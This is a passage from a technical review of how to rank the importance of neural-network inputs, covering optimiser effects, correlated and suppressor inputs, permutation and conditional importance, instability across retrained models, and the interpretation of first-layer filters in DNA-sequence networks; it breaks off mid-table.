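A different optimiser can change how much weight ends up on irrelevant inputs. Kumar (2026), in *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, studied an optimiser called Muon. Before each step, Muon keeps the directions in which the gradient of a weight matrix would move the weights but makes the movements equal in size, which Kumar calls a polar update. For example, if a gradient matrix has 10 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, ordinary gradient descent would move the first weight 100 times as far as the second. A polar update replaces both diagonal entries with 1, so the two weights move equally far.

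Kumar trained ReLU networks with 100 inputs and 50 hidden units on artificial targets that vary in only a few directions of the input space. He then measured what share of the AGOP and of the squared first-layer weights lay in those directions.

| Relevant directions | Share of the AGOP | Share of the squared weights |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 90% | 35% |
| 8 | 85% | 29% |
| 10 | 83% | 29% |
| 12 | 84% | 50% |

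The networks' outputs responded mostly to the relevant directions, yet at least half of the squared weight was in other directions. This rules out the simplest form of the NFA, in which W1ᵀW1 is proportional to the AGOP, because the relevant directions would then have equal shares of the squared weight and the squared gradient. Kumar did not test versions that raise the AGOP to a power.

The ranking could still hold despite this difference. If the eight relevant directions were eight of the inputs, and each group's share were spread evenly among its inputs, a relevant input would have 65 times the mean squared gradient of an irrelevant one, but only 4.7 times the squared column norm. Both measures would give the same order, but the narrower gap in column norms means that random variation between columns could more easily put an irrelevant input ahead of a relevant one. A power relationship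 between the two measures could also explain much of the difference, since taking the square root of the gradient ratio reduces it from 65 to about 8, much closer to 4.7.

The updates help explain the low share of weight. In a network with 50 hidden units and eight relevant directions, one measured update had a squared length of 50 (before multiplying by the step size), of which only 7.9 lay in the relevant directions. The steps also don't shrink as the gradient does, so the weights keep moving even when there is little left to learn.

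The optimiser may not be the only cause. Kumar froze the output weights and used no weight decay, so nothing balanced the layers or shrank the weights along irrelevant directions. He also used exact polar updates without momentum, while Muon in practice uses approximate ones with momentum.

Kumar's experiments also suggest that a score computed as soon as the training loss stops falling may be premature. The loss oscillated around a level that was often flat or rising for thousands of steps, while the AGOP kept aligning with the relevant directions. In 29 of 33 configurations, alignment with the hardest direction to learn was still improving in the second half of training.

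Radhakrishnan and colleagues saw a similar delay with ordinary training. They added a small star to pictures of planes and trucks, and the star's colour indicated the class. The network reached nearly 100 percent accuracy on the training images and about 80 percent on new ones before its first layer had learned anything useful. The star's pixels gained large weights only with further training, and accuracy on new images then rose to 99.38 percent. Ranking the pixels by their first-layer weights as soon as the network fitted its training data would have missed the star, which the network later depended on.

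## What happens when inputs carry overlapping information?

When two inputs carry the same information, a network can make the same predictions from either one or from many combinations of the two. First-layer weights, gradients and permutation scores then all depend on which combination the network learned. Even when inputs overlap only partly, shuffling one of them creates examples that could never occur, and a network may use an input that is unrelated to the target to cancel noise in another.

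### Two identical inputs

Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal, and the target is y = x1. The linear model

f = w1x1 + w2x2

predicts perfectly whenever its weights sum to 1. The table shows three such models, with permutation scores in units of the input's variance.

| Weights | Absolute gradients | Permutation scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
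| 5 and −4 | 5 and 4 | 50 and 32 |

Every score correctly describes its own model. The model with weights 1 and 0 ignores x2, and the one with weights 5 and −4 depends on both inputs. But the two inputs are interchangeable in the data, so a ranking that puts x1 first reflects only the model. Gradients and permutation importance don't help here because the three models are different functions that agree only when x1 = x2. Rescaling a hidden unit, by contrast, changes the weights without changing the function.

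The training method determines which model we get. Weight decay favours equal weights, because 0.5² + 0.5² is the smallest sum of squares for two weights that sum to 1. The lasso penalises the first two models equally, since the absolute weights sum to 1 in both. Without a penalty, the difference between the random starting weights persists through training and determines the ranking. Starting weights of 0.5 and −0.3 end at 0.9 and 0.1, and if we swap the starting weights, the final weights swap too.

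Even when overlapping inputs receive equal weights, the ranking can mislead if there is a third input. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, argue that recording a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit should not change which factor an explanation ranks as important. But it can change the ranking if, for example, the target is temperature + 0.8 × wind, where both inputs are standardised and independent. Temperature ranks first when it has only one column. If a second is added, standardising makes the two identical, and light weight decay gives each a weight of about 0.5. Wind then ranks first by weight, gradient and permutation importance. Its permutation importance is 1.28, compared with 0.5 for each temperature column.

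Shuffling both temperature columns together, in the same order, gives the pair a score of 2 and ranks temperature first again. Shuffling x1 and x2 together would also give a score of 2 for all three models in the table. This only works if we know which inputs belong together.

### Shuffling can create impossible examples

If inputs are correlated, shuffling one of them can produce combinations that don't exist. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. The model has to extrapolate to these cases because its training didn't determine what it should predict for them.

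For example, suppose x1 and x2 are identical and equal 1 or −1 equally often, the target is x1, and the network computes

f = x1 + 10·ReLU(x1 − x2 − 1).

In every real example, the sum inside the ReLU is −1, so the second term and the slope with respect to x2 are both zero. Shuffling x2 produces examples with x1 = 1 and x2 = −1 about a quarter of the time. In those examples, the ReLU outputs 1 and the prediction is off by 10. The permutation score of x2 is therefore 10²/4 = 25, and all of it comes from impossible examples.

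Researchers first noticed this problem in random forests. In 2008, Strobl and colleagues proposed conditional permutation importance, which shuffles an input only among examples that are similar in the other inputs. Foote and Krizanc (2025) report in *TRIP* that this method works on datasets of up to about 500 examples but takes too much computation on large ones.

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, proved that correlation between inputs does not inflate the permutation scores of a linear regression fitted by least squares. They also tested more flexible machine learning models on ten inputs, all independent except x1 and x2, which could be correlated. The target was a weighted sum of the inputs. As the correlation rose, these models tended to give x1 and x2 higher scores, even though the inputs' coefficients in that sum stayed the same.

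According to the paper's subtitle, variable importance "requires at least one more model". That model can be a new predictor trained without the input, or a model of the input that supplies realistic replacement values. Foote and Krizanc note that training a new predictor avoids extrapolation but can take too much computation to be practical.

### Replacing values with realistic ones

Conditional shuffling draws the new value of an input from those that are plausible given the other inputs. If x1 and x2 follow bell curves with correlation r, knowing x2 removes a share r² of the variance of x1. In a correct linear model, the conditional score of x1 is therefore

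2 × coefficient² × variance × (1 − r²).

With r = 0.9, this is 19 percent of the ordinary permutation score. With identical inputs, it is zero.

A simple way to do this is to predict x1 from the other inputs, shuffle the prediction errors among the examples, and add them back to the predictions. But this can produce impossible values. If x1 lies between 0 and 1, a prediction of 0.98 plus a shuffled error of 0.05 gives 1.03. Borgonovo and colleagues avoid this by converting each input's values to fit a bell curve according to their rank in the data. For example, a value higher than 97.5 percent of the others becomes 1.96. They shuffle the errors on this scale and convert the results back, so that no value leaves its original range.

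They also tested knockoffs, artificial copies of the inputs that imitate the relationships among the originals. In their version, they generated the knockoffs on the same bell-curve scale and used them as the replacement values.

On the ten-input test, Borgonovo and colleagues trained linear regressions, neural networks and random forests with 2,000 examples and averaged the results over 50 repetitions. When the correlation between x1 and x2 was 0.9, the correct conditional score for each input was 0.033. For the linear regressions and neural networks, ordinary permutation scores stayed near 0.167, the value for uncorrelated inputs, while both new methods came close to 0.033. The new methods' scores varied more for random forests.

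The ordinary scores accurately reflected how strongly those models respond to x1, whose coefficient is 1. The conditional score ranks x1 below x7, which has a coefficient of only 0.5 but shares no information with other inputs. The conditional score measures what an input adds to the others, so two copies of an essential input would both score zero.

Extrapolation distorted the importance scores more obviously on the Boston house prices. In a linear regression with interaction terms, shuffling ZN, the share of land zoned for large lots, raised the squared error by about 220, although the variance of the prices is only 84. Conditional shuffling reduced the score to 0.72, while knockoffs reduced it only to 54. ZN ranked first before the correction, but the property tax rate and highway access ranked highest after conditional shuffling. SHAP also extrapolated, assigning the tax rate a contribution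 of 448 for one house with a predicted price of 6. In a neural network trained on the same data, the correction lowered the scores of the tax rate and highway access but left them among the most important inputs.

Borgonovo and colleagues prove that their replacement values follow the correct distribution if the inputs have a Gaussian copula, meaning they jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution after the conversion. Suppose instead that x1 and x2 are the coordinates of a random point on a circle. Each value of x2 allows two values of x1, one positive and one negative, that average to zero, so the prediction of x1 is always zero. Shuffling the errors is then the same as shuffling x1 itself, so the correction has no effect and most of the new points fall off the circle.

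### A test for extrapolation

Foote and Krizanc designed the TRIP test to show when ordinary permutation scores are unreliable, so that researchers need the slower methods only when the test finds a problem. It works on random forests:

1. Add a random input, independent of everything else, and train the forest.
2. Shuffle one input. For each example, measure the average distance to the training examples in the same leaves of the trees, which are the ones that determine its prediction.
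3. Do the same after shuffling the random input.
4. Test whether the distances in step 2 differ from those in step 3 by more than chance would explain.

In simulations with 500 examples, the test gave p-values of about 0.0001 or 0.0002 for two correlated inputs and median p-values well above 0.5 for the independent ones. It also detected the inflated scores of two inputs that lie on a circle, even though the two are uncorrelated.

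In another simulation, six of the eight inputs formed two correlated groups of three. Ordinary permutation importance ranked the two independent inputs last, while conditional permutation importance ranked them first. Foote and Krizanc treat the conditional ranking as correct. However, the target was a plain sum of the inputs, so all eight should tie if ranked by their coefficients.

The test becomes less sensitive with many inputs, because distances between examples become more alike. In Foote and Krizanc's experiments on datasets of 50 to 150 examples, its p-values for correlated inputs rose as the number of inputs grew from 10 to 250, whichever distance measure they used. They suggest first combining the inputs into a few groups. A neural network has no leaves, so using the test on one would require a different way to decide which training examples to compare.

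### Inputs that only cancel noise

A suppressor is an input that is unrelated to the target but helps the model use another input. Suppose that

x1 = signal + noise

x2 = noise

y = signal.

For example, one microphone (x1) might record speech and room noise, while another (x2) records only the noise. The best model is f = x1 − x2, which recovers the speech exactly. In the table, the speech and noise are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 4.

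| Score | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute weight or gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Permutation importance | 10 | 8 |
| Conditional permutation importance | 2 | 1.6 |
| Rise in squared error after retraining without the input | 1 | 0.8 |
| Correlation with the target | 0.45 | 0 |

Every score based on a model gives x2 a high value. Conditional shuffling doesn't help, because x2 does add information once x1 is known.

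Haufe and colleagues warned in 2014 that linear models can give large weights to suppressor variables. Wilming and colleagues found the same problem with other methods in two later papers. In the simulations of *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), permutation importance, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation also failed to mark suppressors as unimportant. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* then derived exact formulas for importance scores in a classification problem with two inputs and correlated noise. Most of the methods it covered gave the suppressor a nonzero score.

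Whether this is an error depends on what the score is for. Switching off the second microphone would raise the squared error from 0 to 0.8 even after retraining, close to the error of 1 from always guessing the average. A score of zero for x2 would therefore misdescribe the model. However, it would be a mistake to conclude from a high score that x2 is associated with the target, as a doctor looking for signs of a disease might. To find associated inputs, one can calculate each input's covariance with the model's output, which here is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2.

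*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* acknowledges that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may differ greatly between fields. It recommends running simulations in which the right answer is known, using realistic data from each field.

### Why retraining changes the ranking

The ranking of two inputs can be arbitrary even when they aren't identical. Suppose the target is x1 + x2, and both inputs have variance 1 and correlation r. The model 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 is off by 0.5(x1 − x2), so its mean squared error is 0.5 × (1 − r).

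If the inputs are independent, the model 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 has an error of 0.5, which training would easily correct. If r = 0.99, the error is only 0.005, compared with a target variance of 3.98. With a small or noisy dataset, training may not distinguish this model from the correct one, x1 + x2, or from the reverse model, 0.5x1 + 1.5x2. Yet the permutation scores for x1 and x2 are about 4.5 and 0.5 in the first model, and the reverse model swaps them.

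In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) measured how often this happens with a breast cancer dataset with 30 inputs, which form 435 pairs. They called a pair unstable if its order changed in more than 10 percent of comparisons between retrained models. With SHAP scores, 87 percent of pairs were unstable across 20 neural networks and 37 percent across boosted trees, which are models built from many decision trees in sequence. In a separate comparison of methods, 91 percent of pairs were unstable under permutation importance and 41 percent under SHAP.

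The SHAP scores for the neural networks were estimated from random samples, which could have added instability. To check, Caraker and colleagues repeated the calculation 20 times on one fixed network. Only 11 percent of input pairs were unstable, and this fell to 4 percent with larger samples. Two measurements of the cell nuclei, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98. Their order never changed when the network was fixed, but it changed 40 percent of the time between networks.

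Some of the instability came from the evaluation data, because each model had its own split into training and test examples. When Caraker and colleagues used the same split for every boosted tree model, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37 to 23 percent.

The changes can affect the explanations people receive. In a simulation of 6,602 rejected loan applications, 43 percent of the applicants would have received a different main reason for their rejection depending on which of 25 similar models the lender used. Salary and bonus, two of the correlated income inputs, changed places most often.

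### Faithful, stable and complete

Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking can have all three of the following properties if two equally acceptable models score a pair of inputs in opposite orders:

- Faithful: if a model gives one input a higher score than another, the ranking puts that input higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of inputs in order, with no ties.

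(Completeness here has nothing to do with the requirement that integrated gradients add up to the change in output.)

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose model A scores x1 above x2, and model B scores x2 above x1. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say x1. If the ranking is stable, it also puts x1 first for model B, but to be faithful to model B, it must put x2 first. If the ranking had put x2 first, model A would have produced the same contradiction.

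The argument applies to first-layer weights, gradients, permutation importance and any other score that differs between models in this way. A measure such as the correlation between an input and the target avoids the problem, but only because it doesn't describe a model.

The most important assumption is that the models disagree. Caraker and colleagues derive it from symmetry. If swapping x1 and x2 leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, then swapping their roles in any model gives another model with the same expected error and the two scores reversed. Correlation alone is not enough to derive the disagreement, and symmetric inputs don't need to be correlated. But correlation lets the models disagree by a large margin with almost no loss of accuracy, as in the example with r = 0.99.

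Strongly correlated inputs have an unreliable order when their importance is also similar. The paper's title and abstract apply the result to collinear inputs in general, and the abstract compares ranking a collinear pair to a coin flip, but the paper's own experiments show that this is too broad. Two inputs in the breast cancer data had a correlation of 0.82, but their order changed only 2 percent of the time because one was clearly more important. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, three pairs had correlations between 0.50 and 0.86, and none had an unstable order.

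Caraker and colleagues surveyed how common this is by training 20 boosted tree models on each of 77 public datasets. In 68 percent of the datasets, at least one pair of inputs with a correlation above 0.5 was unstable. They did not repeat the survey with neural networks.

### Averaging over several models

One option is to give up completeness and allow ties. Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models separately, averaging each input's scores, and reporting a tie when the difference between two averages is too small to trust. For the identical inputs, averaging models with weights of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) would produce a tie.

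A related paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), tested this on artificial data with groups of five correlated inputs. It measured stability as the average rank correlation between repeated runs. With a correlation of 0.9 within groups, stability was 0.958 for the best single model and 0.977 for an average over 30 models that differed only in their random seeds. The average took 234 seconds, compared with 44 for the single model. A more selective method, which trained 200 varied models and averaged about 12 of them, was equally stable and took 140 seconds. On the breast cancer data, this method raised stability from 0.376 to 0.925.

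These were all boosted trees, in which each tree corrects the errors left by earlier ones. If the first tree uses one of two similar inputs, later trees tend to keep using it. In neural networks, the arbitrary choices come from the random starting weights instead, so the size of the improvement may be different.

The number of models needed depends on how close the scores are. Let Δ be the true difference between two inputs' average scores, and σ the standard deviation of that difference between models. *The Attribution Impossibility* shows that reducing the chance of a wrong order to 5 percent takes about

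2.71 × σ²/Δ²

models. For worst perimeter and worst area in boosted trees, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so the formula gives 120 models. The paper also reports that the order changed 30 percent of the time with averages of 25 models and never with averages of 50. But it had only 50 models to draw from, so if it drew each model at most once, every average of 50 was the same.

Another option is to average the models' predictions and then score the combined model, which can give very different results from averaging the models' scores. For the identical inputs, models with weights of (5, −4) and (−4, 5) have permutation scores of (50, 32) and (32, 50), which average to 41 for each input. The combined model has weights of (0.5, 0.5), and each input scores only 0.5. The inputs tie either way, but the combined model's scores are much lower because averaging the predictions removes the large opposing weights.

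Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, compared the two approaches for scores that measure the loss from retraining without an input. Errors in these scores come mainly from errors in the models' predictions. Averaging predictions reduces those errors, whereas averaging scores leaves each model's errors in place. If c is the correlation between the predictions of B models, averaging the models multiplies the main error in the score by

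c + (1 − c)/B.

With ten models and c = 0.5, this is 0.55. The derivation assumes that the models trained with and without the input have the same systematic error, which may not hold in practice.

The researchers tested neural networks on three artificial problems with 20 inputs and 512 examples, repeating each test 100 times. Averaging the models gave more accurate scores on all three problems and better separated relevant from irrelevant inputs. They also used blood proteins to predict the body mass index of 46,382 people. Ten boosted tree models explained 54 percent of the variance on average, while their combined predictions explained 62 percent.

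For permutation importance, Paillard and colleagues predict much smaller gains, because the same model makes predictions before and after shuffling, so much of its error cancels. Their analysis assumes all combinations of input values can occur. Identical inputs violate that assumption, which is why the scores of 41 and 0.5 can be so far apart. The correlations in their artificial problems were also no higher than 0.3, so those tests provide little evidence about strong overlap.

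*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* disputes an earlier version of this recommendation, on the grounds that scoring a single ensemble left the ranking unstable. But that ensemble was one boosted model with 2,000 trees, each trained on the errors of the trees before it. The experiment therefore doesn't test the recommendation from Paillard and colleagues, which concerns an average of separately trained models.

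Neither kind of average describes any one network. A hospital that wants to know which measurements its current network depends on needs that network's own scores, even if retraining would change them.

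## What do first-layer filters show in networks that read DNA sequences?

Networks that read DNA usually start with filters, small sets of weights that slide along the sequence. A filter can show a short pattern that the network responds to, though it may show only a fragment of that pattern, depending on how the rest of the network is built. It can't show which positions in a sequence matter.

### Weights that belong to a pattern

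DNA is written as a string of the letters A, C, G and T. Researchers usually give each position four inputs, one for each letter. The input for the letter present equals 1 and the other three equal 0, which is called one-hot encoding. A sequence of 200 letters therefore has 800 inputs.

A filter three letters wide has 12 weights, one for each of the four DNA letters at each position. Suppose its weights are 1 for G at the first position, T at the second and G at the third, and 0 for everything else. The sum of the weights for the letters it covers is 3 at GTG and 2 at GTC. The network computes this sum at every position in the sequence, using the same 12 weights.

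We could write the same calculation as an ordinary first-layer matrix, with one row for each place where the filter can start. The column for "G at position 50" then contains two weights of 1, because G can be the first or the last letter of the pattern, so its norm is √2 ≈ 1.41. The norm for G is the same at every other position away from the ends.

Column norms don't reliably rank the letters either. Exactly one of the four inputs at each position is 1, so we can add 1 to all four weights at a filter's first position and subtract 1 from the filter's bias without changing any sum. The weights for A, C, G and T at that position change from (0, 0, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 2, 1). The column norm of A rises from 0 to 1, although every prediction stays the same.

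### Turning a filter into a motif

Many proteins that switch genes on or off attach to DNA at short patterns called motifs. Kelley, Snoek and Rinn (2016), in *Basset*, trained a network to predict which stretches of DNA are accessible, or open to such proteins, in 164 types of cell. They turned each of its 300 first-layer filters into a motif in three steps:

1. Slide the filter along the test sequences and record its highest activation.
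2. Collect every stretch that activates the filter to more than half of that value.
3. Line up the stretches and count how often each letter occurs at each position.

Koo and Eddy (2019), in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, used a similar method with a cutoff of 70 percent of the highest possible activation. They measured how specific each position of a motif is, in bits:

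information = 2 + Σ p·log2(p),

where p is the frequency of each letter. A position that always has the same letter scores 2 bits, one split evenly between two letters scores 1, and one where all four letters are equally common scores 0.

Adding constants to the weights and adjusting the bias to compensate doesn't change the motif, because the activations stay the same. Multiplying the filter and its bias by a positive number doesn't change it either, because the cutoff is relative to the filter's own maximum. For the same reason, the motif doesn't show how much the network uses the filter.

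### Silencing a filter

Kelley and colleagues measured a filter's influence by fixing its output at its average over the test set, so that it carried no information about the sequence. They then added up the squared changes in predicted accessibility across the 164 cell types. If fixing a filter's output changed the predictions by 0.1 in one cell type, by −0.2 in another and not at all in the rest, its influence would be 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

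Silencing a filter by setting its output to its average instead of zero avoids KAN-KO's error with a constant edge function. A constant output already equals its average, so silencing that filter changes nothing.

Overlap between filters still complicates these scores. The motif of CTCF, a protein that helps organise the genome's structure, was the most predictive of accessibility, and 12 filters covered different parts and variants of it. Silencing one filter leaves the other 11 in place, so that filter's score may understate how much the network depends on the motif. Kelley and colleagues also tested motifs directly by inserting known ones into the middle of many sequences and measuring how the predictions changed.

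Only 45 percent of the filters matched a known motif in a database. Many of the others matched part of a known motif, and some responded to the general composition of the sequence, such as a high share of G and C.

### Similar accuracy with different filters

Koo and Eddy investigated why so many filters fail to match a motif. They generated 25,000 random sequences of 200 letters and implanted one to five motifs in each, drawn from the motifs of 12 proteins. The networks had to predict which proteins' motifs each sequence contained.

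Each network had 30 first-layer filters, each 19 letters wide, followed by max-pooling. Max-pooling divides the sequence into windows and keeps only each filter's largest value in each window, discarding its exact position. The network then had a second layer of 128 filters, another round of pooling, and an ordinary hidden layer. Koo and Eddy varied the size of the first pooling window and adjusted the second so that the two sizes always multiplied to 100, which gave the hidden layer the same number of values in every network.

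The table shows averages over five training runs. Accuracy is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen sequence with a motif higher than a randomly chosen sequence without it.

| First pooling window | Accuracy (AUC) | Filters matching any motif in the database | Filters matching an implanted motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no pooling) | 0.972 | 24% | 0.7% |
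| 2 | 0.966 | 24% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.955 | 45% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.964 | 99% | 97% |
| 25 | 0.973 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 | 0.961 | 93% | 92% |
| 100 | 0.958 | 89% | 88% |

The networks with windows of 1 and 25 were equally accurate, but almost none of the first network's filters matched an implanted motif, while nearly all of the second's did. Someone who looked only at the first network's filters might conclude that it had not learned the motifs.

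The table also shows that a database match is weak evidence that a filter has learned a motif present in the data. With a window of 4, 45 percent of the filters matched a known motif, but most of those motifs were not in the data. Basset's 45 percent comes from real DNA, a different database and a different statistical threshold, so its matches may be more meaningful. However, there was no list of implanted motifs to check them against.

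### Why fragments can be enough

Koo and Eddy explain the result with two filters that respond to the fragments GTG and CAC. Suppose the network must distinguish three patterns: CACGTG, GTGCAC, and CAC followed by any three letters and then GTG. With a pooling window of 3, the second layer can detect which fragment came first and roughly how far apart they were, so it can assemble the full patterns. With a window of 20, it can often detect only that both fragments occurred somewhere nearby, which is true of all three patterns.

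Training changes the filters only while the changes reduce the error. If the second layer can assemble motifs from fragments, the error becomes small and the first-layer filters stop changing before they contain whole motifs. Otherwise, the error stays high until the first layer learns whole motifs.

Several further experiments support this explanation:

- In the network without first-layer pooling, 85 percent of the second-layer filters matched implanted motifs. When Koo and Eddy added another layer before the pooling, the motifs appeared in the third layer instead, where 89 percent of the filters matched.
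- With a pooling window of 2, narrowing the second-layer filters from five positions to one stopped them from combining neighbouring fragments. The share of first-layer filters matching an implanted motif rose from 0.7 to 75 percent.
- Filters only three letters wide worked well with a pooling window of 2, giving an AUC of 0.968, although none matched an implanted motif. With a window of 50, the AUC fell to 0.65.

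The number of filters that match a motif doesn't measure its importance either. The 12 proteins' motifs were equally likely to appear, yet some matched more filters than others, probably because they were easier to find from random starting weights. Increasing the number of filters from 30 to 120, with a window of 25, lowered the share that matched an implanted motif from 98 to 89 percent.

Networks with more readable filters performed slightly worse on real DNA. Koo and Eddy trained the same kinds of network on sequences of 1,000 letters where experiments had detected binding by at least one of the 12 proteins. Adding first-layer pooling with a window of 25 raised the share of filters matching the proteins' known motifs from 2 percent to 75 percent, but lowered the AUC from 0.918 to 0.903. With 120 filters instead of 30, the network with pooling reached an AUC of 0.920. A network that can't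 assemble motifs from fragments benefits from more filters because it needs one for every pattern.

### Designing filters to be readable

First-layer filters can also learn whole motifs without large pooling windows. In *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations*, Koo and Ploenzke (2021) replaced ReLU with the exponential function e^z in the first layer and kept ReLU elsewhere. More than 90 percent of the filters then matched implanted motifs, even in networks with small pooling windows or more layers, where few or none had matched with ReLU.

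The exponential exaggerates differences between strong and weak matches. If a filter's sum is 4 at a motif and 1 at a chance resemblance, ReLU passes on 4 and 1, but the exponential passes on 54.6 and 2.7. Later layers would have difficulty correcting amplified noise, so training favours filters that respond strongly only to useful patterns.

*ExplaiNN* uses the exponential for this reason. It also passes each filter's output through its own separate small network, then takes a weighted sum of the networks' results. This makes the model additive, with filters in place of inputs, so each filter's contribution to a prediction is easy to isolate.

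*A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) instead adds a penalty when two active filters have nonzero weights for the same part of a sequence. In Basset, several filters learned the CTCF motif. The penalty makes this duplication less likely, but two filters can still split a long motif between them.

### Changing one letter at a time

A filter's motif describes a pattern the filter detects across many sequences. To find out which letters matter in a particular sequence, researchers can change each letter to each of the other three and recalculate the prediction each time, a method called in silico mutagenesis. Basset reads sequences of 600 letters, so each sequence has 1,800 such mutations.

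Kelley and colleagues gave each position two scores. The loss score is the largest fall in the prediction from any of the three possible base changes, and the gain score is the largest rise. For example, if the prediction is 0.7 and the three changes give 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, the loss score is 0.5 and the gain score is 0.1. High loss scores can reveal a working motif, and high gain scores show where a mutation could create one.

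At one position in the genome, some people have a T and others have a C, and the C is associated with the skin condition vitiligo. Changing the T to a C raised the predicted accessibility in embryonic stem cells from 0.8 to 73 percent by creating a CTCF motif. Laboratory data supported the prediction, since the bound DNA had the C in all 11 cell types with significant CTCF binding at the site.

Changing one letter at a time can miss a motif that appears twice in a sequence. If either copy is enough, damaging one may not change the prediction. Testing pairs of changes would reveal this, but a sequence of 200 letters has 600 possible single mutations and 179,100 double ones. *Visualizing complex feature interactions and feature sharing in genomic deep neural networks* gives this rapid growth as the reason such methods fail to find interactions between letters.

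### Gradients for inputs that are only 0 or 1

A gradient-based map takes one backward pass for each output, instead of a new prediction for every mutation. But a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in an input, and a real mutation switches one input from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. Suppose the filter for GTG has a bias of −2.5 and a ReLU. At GTC, its sum is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so its output and gradient are both zero. Changing the C to a G raises the output to 0.5, an increase that a gain score measures but that does not show up in the gradient.

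One-hot encoding also creates an artefact in the gradient. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, point out that the four inputs at a position always sum to 1 in real data, so training doesn't determine how the network behaves when they don't. The gradient includes this arbitrary behaviour. In the example where we added 1 to four weights and adjusted the bias, the slopes of the filter's sum change from (0, 0, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 2, 1), although both filters give the same output for every DNA sequence.

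Their correction subtracts the average of the four slopes at each position, so both versions become (−0.25, −0.25, 0.75, −0.25). Mutation scores don't need this correction because a mutated sequence is still valid DNA.

To measure the artefact, Majdandzic and colleagues calculated the angle between each gradient and the directions that keep the sum of the four inputs at 1. In networks trained on artificial sequences, about 5 to 15 percent of positions had angles above 60°, and 20 to 40 percent had angles above 30°. The 60° threshold is more informative because the angle in the example is already 30° when only the slope for G is nonzero, and rises to 71° after the constant is added.

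The correction consistently brought the maps closer to the known motifs for plain gradients, integrated gradients and two other gradient-based methods. It can't remove noise from other sources.

Koo and Ploenzke compared mutation scores with several of these methods on artificial sequences. Mutation scores located the implanted motifs most reliably, and using the exponential activation in the first layer improved all the methods. More accurate networks did not necessarily give clearer maps.

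### Current practice

Researchers still examine first-layer filters, often alongside other methods. *Large-scale data-driven pre-trained DNA models enhance performance across diverse genomics tasks* builds motifs from DNA stretches that activate a filter above 80 percent of its maximum, and uses gradient times input to find the most predictive positions. The software library *DeepGeSeq* includes a case study that retrains Basset's architecture on data from mouse tissues and examines the motifs the network learns.

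Other studies find motifs without relying on the filters. *The evolution of gene regulation in mammalian cerebellum development* combines single-letter mutations, SHAP-based scores for each letter, and TF-MoDISco, a program that groups similar high-scoring stretches from many sequences into motifs. Because TF-MoDISco starts from scores for the whole network's output, it can recover a motif that the first layer holds only in fragments.

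Researchers can also test a whole motif at once. An example in *Tangermeme*, a software toolkit, places the pattern ATGATGTCAT in the middle of 100 random sequences and compares the average predictions before and after.

Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, used single-letter mutations to interpret a model that reads a million DNA letters at once. The model takes just under a second to score a mutation, so scoring all three million possible mutations of one input could take about five weeks on a single processor. They instead mutated short regions of interest.

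One such region contained an insertion found in patients with leukaemia, which activates the cancer gene TAL1 from 7,500 letters away. In the normal sequence, no mutation within 40 letters of the site had any predicted effect on TAL1. With the insertion, the mutation scores showed a new motif for the protein MYB, which earlier laboratory work had also found, and a second motif nearby whose role is unknown.

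A mutation score shows that the model's prediction depends on a DNA letter, but doesn't prove that the cell depends on it too. The review *Deep Learning for Deciphering the Plant Cis-Regulatory Code* recommends choosing a laboratory test that matches the claim. It describes a wheat study that combined integrated gradients with single-letter mutations, then tested two promoter mutations using genes that make cells glow. The tests supported the predicted changes in activity, but researchers would need to edit those letters in the wheat plant's own genome to show that the plant needs them.

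## Which method ranks inputs best when the answer is known?

No method ranks inputs best in every published test. In the most direct comparison, inputs selected by first-layer weights were about as useful as those selected by gradients. In a benchmark with known relevant inputs, gradient-based scores and permutation importance nearly tied. The best method often depends on how researchers define a correct ranking and whether the network learned the task.

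### Three ways to judge a ranking

Researchers can simulate data so that they know which inputs determine the target, then check whether a method ranks those inputs first. Koo and Eddy did this by implanting motifs in random DNA. The test assumes that the network relies on the inputs that determine the target. If it has learned to use noise inputs, a score that ranks them highly describes the network correctly but fails the test. The formula used to generate the data can also suit one method better than another.

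With real data, researchers can keep only the top-ranked inputs, train a new model on them and measure its accuracy. This test favours rankings that suit the new model. It also can't distinguish between two sets of inputs that carry the same information.

A third test removes the top-ranked inputs, retrains the model and measures how much accuracy it loses. Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced it for image classifiers in 2019 under the name "remove and retrain". Without retraining, a model might fail only because it had never seen images with missing pixels. But a retrained model can make up for a missing input by using another that carries some of the same information.

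For example, suppose x1 and x2 are always equal, x3 is independent of them, all three have variance 1, and the target is x1 + 0.5x3. The network computes exactly this formula and ignores x2, so its permutation scores are 2 for x1, 0 for x2 and 0.5 for x3. The table shows the squared error of a new linear model.

| Ranking | Error with only the top two inputs | Error without the top input |
|---|---|---|
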